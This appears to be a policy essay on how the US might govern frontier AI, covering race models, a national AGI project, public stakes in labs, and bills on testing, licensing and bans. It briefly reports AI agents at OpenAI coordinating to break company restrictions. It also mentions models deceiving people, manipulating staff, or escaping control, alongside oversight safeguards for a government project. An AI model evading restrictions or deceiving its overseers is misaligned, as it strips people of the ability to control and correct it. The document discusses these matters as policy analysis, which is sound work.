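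### What later models change

The finding about information has held up least well. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that countries compete less when they learn they are far apart in the race, but may compete harder when they learn they are close.

Rivals that can watch and respond to each other may restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low compared with the gains from racing, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or both hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When the risk is high enough, the firms can sustain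 restraint but not a permanent race. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), describes firms that face a high risk and would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals did.

Firms can therefore restrain themselves without government intervention. But in these models they consider only their own lost profits, so they might keep racing at a level of danger the public would not accept. Restraint is also harder when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. For this reason, Fudenberg and Koh see value in outside evaluators who track what a lab is developing before release. This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 advice, and more relevant to labs that release models several times a year.

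People do not always respond to danger the way they do in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum private risk was 90 percent. The game was artificial and its players were not running companies, but the result gives reason to doubt that fear alone would slow a race.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number of competitors, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

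*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how much a common rule would help. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that held all three to the pace best for them jointly would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. If one lab slowed down alone, it would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. The starting figures come from a scenario rather than measurements, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the percentages.

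If every lab had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety but could still race, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall only to about 54 percent. A required safeguard may therefore be a weak remedy for a race, though it may be the right one when firms cannot pay for the harm they cause.

### From market failure to government direction

These arguments give good support to the claim that companies will not provide enough security by themselves, but much less to government direction, because most of the problems have narrower remedies, such as subsidies, compulsory insurance and shared intelligence. Shavell also discusses making a firm's parent company liable and imposing criminal penalties on managers, who may fear prison more than bankruptcy.

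The liability system for nuclear power combines several of these remedies. Trout (2024) proposes applying it to frontier AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, with mandatory insurance and strict but limited liability for developers. The limit is a weakness because firms can again ignore any harm above it. Still, the nuclear system shows that a government can deal with catastrophic risk while private companies own and run the plants.

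The race is the hardest problem to solve without government direction. A limit on how fast labs may develop their models would overrule them on one of their most important decisions, even if they could still choose their own research. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, and the entry of a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances. By extension, the 2013 model implies that a single team would be best, because it would have nobody to race against. But a private monopoly would meet that condition too, so the case for public ownership needs a separate reason to trust the government more. A federal project would also end the race only within the United States. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, in which case a government that had merged all the American labs would still have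 a rival.

### Governments fail too

Public choice economists object that a government would not necessarily do better where a market fails. They assume that officials and voters follow their own interests, as buyers and sellers do, so they argue that a flawed market should be compared with a flawed government. James Buchanan, one of the school's founders, asked in *Which Goods Should Be Public* when people would choose to supply something through politics rather than markets.

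Officials, like firms, do not bear all the consequences of their decisions. A regulator who approves a model that causes a disaster will be blamed for it, but one who blocks a useful medical model will rarely hear from the patients it would have helped. A politician eager to beat China may instead be too permissive. Companies also have more at stake in the rules than the public does and so lobby harder over them, which fits Senator Hawley's worry about captured regulators. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits.

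Officials may also know too little. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that regulation alone falls short for this reason, while liability alone falls short because some firms escape suit or cannot pay. Either could be the better tool on its own, but using both is generally better still, which is the strongest reply to the public choice objection. A safety rule can set a minimum for firms with too little to lose from a lawsuit, and the threat of a lawsuit can discourage dangers the regulator did not foresee.

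Trout points out that the government cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or to refuse help to the victims of a major disaster. Taxpayers therefore already carry part of the risk and have an interest in reducing it. Even the government could not pay for a disaster that threatened human survival.

The public choice objection is much stronger against some policies than others. Officials can pay for software repairs while knowing little about frontier research, but they must know whether a safeguard works before requiring it. They would have to know even more to direct research, because they would be judging which projects were promising and which were dangerous before anyone had seen the results. Supporters of direction can answer that some dangers arise inside a lab, long before a regulator has a finished model to test. This assumes that officials running a project would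 recognize the danger sooner than inspectors visiting a private one.

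## The case for a government-run or government-owned project

People who want the government to build or own frontier AI have different reasons, which lead them to propose different institutions. Some want to beat China and keep dangerous models out of enemy hands, so they favor a secret project run like a military program. Others object to a few companies gaining so much wealth and power, and want the public to own the labs or a share of them. A more modest plan would leave the private labs alone and have the government build its own.

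### A national security project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a government project in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that he published in June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him from its safety staff. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would end up "at the helm" of AI development by 2027 or 2028.

He argued that superintelligence is a matter of national defense because it would give whoever held it a decisive military advantage. In his view, a startup cannot protect it from Chinese intelligence, and no chief executive should command the equivalent of a nuclear arsenal. He added that the government has a chain of command and long experience of keeping secrets.

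Aschenbrenner expected the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) and work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without officials confiscating the companies. Shareholders might keep their shares under this arrangement, but it would still be hard nationalization if officials had full operating control.

The argument depends heavily on superintelligence being near. Someone who expects it to take decades could accept everything Aschenbrenner wrote about the danger and still see no need for a project now. AI is an exception for Aschenbrenner, who also wrote, as Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, that he would "almost never advocate for heavy government involvement" in technology or industry.

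In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of intellectual work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites this as a sign that the government may want more control. However, the commission's specific recommendations were closer to an industrial subsidy. It wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed. Private contractors also did much of the work on the Manhattan Project, but an Army general told them what to build, and the commission's plan had no one in that role.

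A merged project would have more computing power than any single lab. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimated that putting the country's AI computing under one organization would alone bring larger training runs forward by about a year. With funding comparable to the Apollo program's as a share of the economy, a project could have carried out a training run of about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by the end of 2027 instead of the end of the decade. That is 3,000 times the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. No such project has begun, so the 2027 date no longer means much, but pooling would still speed up development. That will appeal to people who are mainly worried about China, but not to those who fear losing control of AI.

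### Rules for a safer project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how the government could centralize AI development safely, without taking a position on whether it should. The paper warns that a careless or insecure project might damage national security more than the current arrangement does. It also describes how officials might set up a project without buying any company. Under a literal reading of the Defense Production Act, the government could claim so much of the country's computing power that no one else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts.

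The project would answer to a civilian board of technical experts, to which Congress would give binding authority. For each large model, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the next step was acceptably safe. They would do so at four points:

- before training begins
- after the first and largest phase of training
- before the project uses the model for its own research
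- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

The board could let them continue only by a supermajority.

Between these checkpoints, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run. One designated colleague would carry out the request, and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision on when to resume. The president could also order a halt, but the order would have to go through the same colleague because the data centers would have no outside connection.

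Staff would have to report dangerous AI abilities at levels well below those that would trigger a pause. Auditors would check whether the project followed its own rules, and a separate team would only estimate the risk. Another group would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI, in case the United States decided to seek one.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also separate the people who track China's progress from the people who build the models, because the builders could exaggerate how close China was to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress.

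As a last safeguard, the project would set a hard limit on how much AI could speed up development by doing AI research. If development went 30 times faster, human reviewers might need to put in at least 30 times as many hours to keep up.

Such rules would be easier to apply in a single government project. With no domestic rivals, it could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that another American lab would ignore it. By contrast, Anthropic's safety policy, as of late 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

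But Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for models far more capable than today's, so a project that followed these rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. A pause would be hard to reconcile with the commission's goal of racing to AGI. A president who believed that China was only months behind would be tempted to overrule the board or ask Congress to weaken it. The best safety argument for a project therefore requires a government willing to go slowly, even though the promise of speed is most likely to persuade Congress to pay for one.

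### One project or several

The obvious objection to a national project is that it would remove competition and the independent checks that come with it. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, found the effects of a single project on racing and security hard to predict. Merging the Western labs would end the race between them but could intensify the one with China. One project might be easier to guard than several, but foreign spies would try harder to get into it. The researchers were more confident that a single project would concentrate power, and this was the main reason they tentatively opposed it.

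Merging the American labs might not reduce racing if it turned a commercial rivalry into a bitter national one. In the simplest version of the 2013 race model, five teams with an enmity of 0.4 take the same precautions as two teams with an enmity of 1, so greater enmity could cancel the gain from having fewer teams.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with continued, lightly regulated private development. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as likely to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. They rate the risk of misuse by criminals and terrorists as high under private development but low under a national project, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models. They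 rate the risks of war and permanent tyranny as medium under private development and high under a national project. These ratings are judgments, and Barnett and Scher would prefer an international halt to advanced AI development over either option. On their ratings, the case for a national project is strongest for people whose main fear is that dangerous models will spread.

Competition among labs also gives outsiders information. When one company says that a safeguard is impossible, officials can ask whether its rivals have managed it. Competition also lets an engineer who thinks a lab is reckless go to work for another. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes replacing these checks with auditors, whistleblower protections and a formal process for resolving dissent. Several federal agencies already have channels for dissent, but fear of retaliation has often kept employees from using them, and some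 who did use them suffered for it.

Supporters can reply that the present checks are also weak, because there are few labs and they face similar commercial pressure. That is a good reason to want an outside authority over the labs, but such an authority does not require merging them. The government could also help several labs guard their model weights, which would provide some of the security benefit of a single project while keeping the labs in competition.

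### Public ownership for public benefit

Charles Jennings, a former AI company executive, argued in *Politico* in August 2023 that nationalization was the only way to control AI. More recent proposals focus more on who benefits from AI. The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman also called for public ownership in October 2026.

Schneier and Sanders propose splitting OpenAI and Anthropic in two, but only if the companies fail financially. Public agencies resembling the national laboratories would develop the models. The data centers would become something like water or electric utilities, with local or regional owners and strictly regulated prices. The models would be open and trained only on properly licensed data, and they would never promote advertisers' products. The agencies would also avoid repeating one another's expensive training runs.

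Such a lab would be very different from Aschenbrenner's project. Schneier and Sanders want scientific cooperation and openness, and they call the pursuit of AGI fanciful and antisocial. A security project would keep its models secret and exist solely to build AGI. A politician who promised to "nationalize AI" could mean either project, and choosing one would disappoint supporters of the other.

Schneier and Sanders are right that a product can be worth a great deal to its users and still make little money for its seller, especially if competitors offer something nearly as good for less. But they also write that open and Chinese competitors are only a few months behind and give their models away. If so, users would lose much less from OpenAI's collapse than its popularity suggests. The case for a rescue would then depend on other reasons, such as avoiding reliance on Chinese models or keeping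 an experienced research team.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who is not the Sanders of that essay, wants the public to own half of the AI companies without waiting for them to fail. He argues that they built their models from the collective knowledge of humanity. On June 18, 2026, he introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A company with other large businesses would have to separate them from its AI business. A public fund would hold the shares and pay a dividend. If the fund held an estimated $7 trillion and paid out 5 percent,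 each American would receive more than $1,000 a year.

### What a stake would let the government decide

The proposals differ greatly in the control they would give the government.

| Proposal | Public share | How the government would get it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's offer | 1 to 5 percent | Donation by the company | A small vote at most |
| Senator Sanders's bill | 50 percent | Tax paid in stock | Half the votes and half the board |
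| Schneier and Sanders | All of it | Takeover after a financial collapse | Full control, with oversight by Congress |

Senator Sanders wants the government to get influence over AI companies as well as money from them. In an opinion article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he wrote that the government would have voting shares and equal representation on each company's board. Seven commissioners would cast the public's votes. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

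With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. The board seats would matter more for safety, because shareholders vote on directors and mergers but seldom on whether to release a product. An evenly divided board could stop a release that required its approval, but it could not easily make managers adopt a safeguard they opposed.

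The dividend could also weaken the public's control. Fast-growing companies often pay little or nothing to shareholders, and OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If the fund had to sell 5 percent of its shares to pay the first year's dividend, its stake would fall from 50 percent to 47.5 percent, and it could no longer block decisions on its own.

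American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that federal directors would slow innovation and deprive customers of new products. Senator Sanders might accept the first point, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

President Trump was more sympathetic to public stakes in AI companies than most of his party. On June 5, 2026, he confirmed that officials were considering a plan under which "pieces could be given to the American public" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). He said he and Senator Sanders were not far apart on some of the economics. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had warned against nationalization that morning.

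The idea came largely from OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been discussing it with officials for more than a year, and the company had already proposed a public wealth fund that could pay returns to American households. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that the company would donate between 1 and 5 percent of its equity to the government. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, Altman suggested that the other leading AI companies each give 5 percent too.

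By early July, no deal had been announced, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as still at an early stage.

Such a donated stake would do almost nothing for security. It could even make officials less willing to hold back a dangerous model, because doing so would lower the value of the public's shares. If only OpenAI gave shares, the government would also have a reason to favor it over Anthropic. Altman's plan for all the leading companies to contribute would reduce that problem, but the government would still gain by protecting them from newcomers.

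The terms of a stake can matter more than its size. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration holds stakes in about 20 companies, some of them through "golden" shares. A golden share lets its owner veto certain decisions, however small the stake. The government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025. A golden share in a frontier lab could let officials block the release of a model or the sale of its weights.

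### A public lab beside the private ones

Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of Vanderbilt University propose a less drastic plan in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). They want the government to fund, own and operate AI systems, and to regulate private AI companies somewhat like public utilities. They worry mainly that a government that buys all its AI from a few companies will come to depend on them.

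If the Pentagon had had a good enough model of its own during its dispute with Anthropic over the company's terms of service, it could have used that model instead, and Anthropic could have kept its terms. A public lab would also employ people who know how to train large models, and they could advise regulators who otherwise have to rely on what companies tell them.

This plan largely avoids the objection to a single project, since the private labs would keep competing. But a public lab would not stop a private one from releasing something dangerous, so Sitaraman and Pascal also propose regulation. Another competitor could also make a race worse, especially if the public lab had orders to beat China.

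How advanced the lab would need to be depends on its purpose. Schneier and Sanders mention public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, which can serve schools and government offices without leading the world. A lab meant to free the military from its suppliers would have to stay close to the frontier, which would cost far more.

### "Potential nationalization" in draft bills

Nationalization has also appeared in proposed legislation, though in a weaker form than some headlines implied. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) includes the phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures." Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI companies in 2023, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025.

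The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. One of the program's eight tasks would be to develop options, such as nationalization, for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The bill would not authorize the department to take over a company. The secretary of energy would send Congress recommendations for federal oversight within 360 days, and Congress would need to pass another law before the government could act on a proposal to nationalize.

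However, the bill defines superintelligence broadly. AI would qualify if it could match human performance in most areas, work independently for long periods and potentially modify itself in ways that might escape human control. It would not have to far exceed human ability, so the program might have to consider nationalization earlier than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

The testing provisions would have a more immediate effect. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to take part in the program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who failed to comply, or who deployed a model without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called this "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", quoted in the libertarian magazine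 *Reason* (2025). Ball's description goes further than the text, which requires companies to participate but does not require their models to pass. The department could still delay a release by asking for more information.

The nationalization language attracted support from people who fear superintelligence. In MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a supporter of the bill welcomed the language as a sign that the senators took the danger seriously. Such support is compatible with MIRI's opposition to a national race, because a government could also take over the labs to shut down their most dangerous projects.

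Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, released a much larger draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act on March 18, 2026. It contains a testing program with the same name and in the same department as the one in the earlier Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Blackburn cosponsored that bill the same week, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), so it is probably the source of the program.

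The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) criticizes Senator Blackburn's draft bill for directing the Department of Energy to study nationalizing AI labs. It also argues that giving the department model weights would create another target for spies. Intruders broke into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons. The think tank favors voluntary testing, but its evidence also counts against a national project, whose supporters often assume that the government would protect secrets better.

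Neither proposal has come close to becoming law. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when the law firm Manatt reviewed it in *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and had moved no further by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

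## The case for private development under binding federal rules

The testing program in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would work just as well without nationalizing any lab, and supporters of binding rules want the testing without the provisions on nationalization. Under their approach, private companies would design, train and sell frontier models, and Congress would set conditions that every company must meet.

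Labs know more than any agency about how to build AI, and investors already pay for it, so a government takeover would risk both advantages. But no lab could pay for the worst harm it might cause, and one that slows down to be careful may lose its lead. A rule that binds every lab removes that disadvantage, and officials can write one without deciding which research is promising. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

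### How each rule works

Mandatory reporting gives officials information that labs might otherwise withhold. Officials cannot respond to a training run they don't know about, and a lab has little reason to volunteer bad news about its own security. A reporting law specifies what a company must disclose, when, and at what model size the duty begins. The company still decides everything else, so reporting alone would not stop a lab that disclosed a dangerous plan.

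Security standards for model weights address theft, which mostly harms people outside the lab. Regulators could list the measures they want, such as vetting staff and capping how much data may leave the building. Or they could require a result, for example that a hired team of professional intruders must fail to steal the weights within a month. Inspectors can check a list more easily, but a company can satisfy a list without being secure. Under either kind of standard, the lab would still choose what to train and whom to serve, but it could not release a covered model as open-weight, because it cannot both guard the weights and publish them.

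Tests before release catch problems that a lab in a hurry might miss. Evaluators pick a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, and try to draw it out of the model. Ideally they test a version without safeguards as well as the one customers will get. If the results exceed a limit fixed in advance, the lab can retrain the model, add filters or sell it only to vetted customers. Failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it, because more skilled evaluators might still find it. Testing before release also comes too late for dangers inside the lab, where staff use the model before the public does.

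Licensing requires a lab to satisfy officials that a model is safe before releasing it, whereas without licensing officials must show that a model is dangerous to stop its release. Suppose a review takes four months and one model in 20 turns out to be dangerous. Licensing would keep that model off the market during the review, but it would also delay 19 harmless models by four months each, which is expensive when a frontier model loses much of its value within months. Licensing therefore makes most sense where a single release could do enormous, irreversible harm. A license can cover a company, as a bank charter does, or each product, as drug approval does. In both cases the company still chooses what to research but loses control over when it can release its models.

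Incident reports let other labs learn from one lab's mistake. A company that catches its model breaking into someone else's network has reasons to keep quiet, and a rival may then repeat the error. A company that reports an incident still decides how to fix the problem. However, reporting deadlines usually run from discovery. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. A 72-hour reporting deadline would not have shortened that delay, so a reporting law also needs to require companies to monitor their own systems.

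The power to halt a deployment covers dangers that appear only once people are using a model. It barely burdens a company until officials use it, and how often they can use it depends on what they must prove. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 set a high threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a model only if they could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Officials would therefore have to wait if they saw a danger building slowly. A halt also works only for models that run on a company's own servers or a cloud provider's, because officials can't recall open-weight models that people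 have already downloaded.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, was the first federal attempt to bind frontier labs, and it used reporting requirements to do so. The Executive Office of the President's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. The term meant a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological and other weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, which was sensible because someone who steals the weights may be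 able to remove them.

The order based these demands on the Defense Production Act (DPA). It presented them as a way to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. Companies had to report:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them
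- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response

Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

Until the department wrote its own definitions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. The duty also covered any cluster whose chips were in one data center, had fast connections between them, and could together in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs are less efficient, but officials could still have used the cluster reports to see where someone could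 train a reportable model within weeks.

The order did not let officials stop a training run or a release. Until the government issued guidance on red-team testing, companies had to report the results of any relevant tests they had run. This provision did not require them to run any, so a lab that skipped the tests had less to report than one that ran them.

Another part of the order relied on emergency economic powers instead of the DPA. It required the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on the companies' machines. Without such rules, a foreign developer could have avoided the cluster reports by renting chips in the United States.

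President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Supporters of binding rules have since sought legislation, because a new president cannot repeal a statute alone.

So far the states have done more than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

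### The bills in Congress

On June 4, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released the first large bipartisan proposal of 2026 for federal AI rules. In exchange for those rules, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft would also have required audits of the leading labs twice a year, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

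Obernolte and Trahan then led the FRONTIER Act, listed as H.R. 9925 in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, one of which would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The table compares the main bills that would bind frontier labs. The three Commerce Department bills are the most recent.

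| Bill | Models covered | Enforcer | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | Energy Department | Testing program, with fines of at least $1 million a day | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Advanced models | Commerce Department | Evaluation by independent organizations | House bill without its former Republican co-leader |
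| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Advanced models | Commerce Department | Federal approval before release | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Frontier models | Commerce Department | Federal tests and safety standards, with civil penalties | House discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | 10<sup>25</sup> training operations or more | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Pause, then federal approval, with up to 20 years in prison | Introduced in September 2026 |

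*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three Commerce bills, all of which would set up a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER would set no binding safety standards, which would leave labs freer but less sure what might get a model blocked. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalize the administration's current approach of relying on voluntary agreements.

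SAFE would go furthest inside the labs, where federal evaluators would test models before employees used them and again before public release. Developers would also be liable when their models did something unintended that harmed a third party. Federal safety standards would cover some of the dangers that lawsuits do not.

SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) slow the race between labs by making companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources they put into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would let it ban fully automated AI research. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a common speed limit lowered the risk of catastrophe far more than a rule on safety spending did. Shareholders would still own a lab under such a limit, but the government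 would have much more control over it than the Federal Aviation Administration has over Boeing.

Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost at once. If Congress passed SAFE in January 2027, most of the rules would start in the summer of 2028.

Companies would prefer one federal law to many state ones. Stan reported that the Senate negotiators' September draft would have overridden state AI laws. But none of the three Commerce bills would override stronger state laws, and Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling".

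President Trump has opposed regulation, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus among lawmakers in September. Democrats will control Congress from January, when bills that have not passed will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Overriding a veto would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so the bills will need Republican support unless the president changes his mind. Of the three bills, only SAFE has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

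### A ban and a pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want stricter limits than any of these. In March 2026, Sanders introduced a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Congress, 2026), that would halt construction until Congress passed AI safeguards. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on September 23, targets the models themselves.

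The proposal from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban systems that surpass human ability in most areas, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Work on models trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations would stop immediately. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

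The pause therefore has no fixed end. It would continue if Congress refused to fund the department or the Senate refused to confirm its leaders. Supporters might see that as a safeguard against relying on an unfinished regulator. Opponents could reasonably say that it would let a minority of senators prolong a temporary measure for years.

Much would also depend on how the bill defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition would have banned artificial general intelligence, which several labs openly aim to build. The September version covers only AI that exceeds human ability, but a lab may not know whether a model does so until after training it. The bill would also ban "precursor" abilities, including deceiving humans. Chatbots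 can already mislead people, so a strict reading might cover models now on sale. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders's office compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

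Supporters object to a private race because they don't believe companies will stop by themselves. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all promised to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, but Sanders says none has taken meaningful steps to back up the promise. Casar calls advanced AI "less regulated than the average food truck". Some people inside the industry agree that it needs outside limits. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, both backed the bill. Scholz thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path.

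The same reasoning counts against a government race. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, it would be no safer in federal hands, and a national project would give China a reason to hurry. Sanders opposes competing to build such a system at all, though he supports public ownership and wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. He wants President Trump to negotiate limits with China's leader, Xi Jinping, as Ronald Reagan did with Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear weapons, and the bill would make a worldwide ban the aim of American policy.

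Critics reply that the American pause would begin immediately, whether or not China agreed to anything. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and favors a deal with China, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". The bill had little chance of passing Congress in 2026.

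### What could go wrong with binding rules

Critics of all these bills say AI changes too quickly for legislation. If developers halve the computing needed for the same ability each year, then after three years a model that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes only 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and a fixed threshold no longer covers it.

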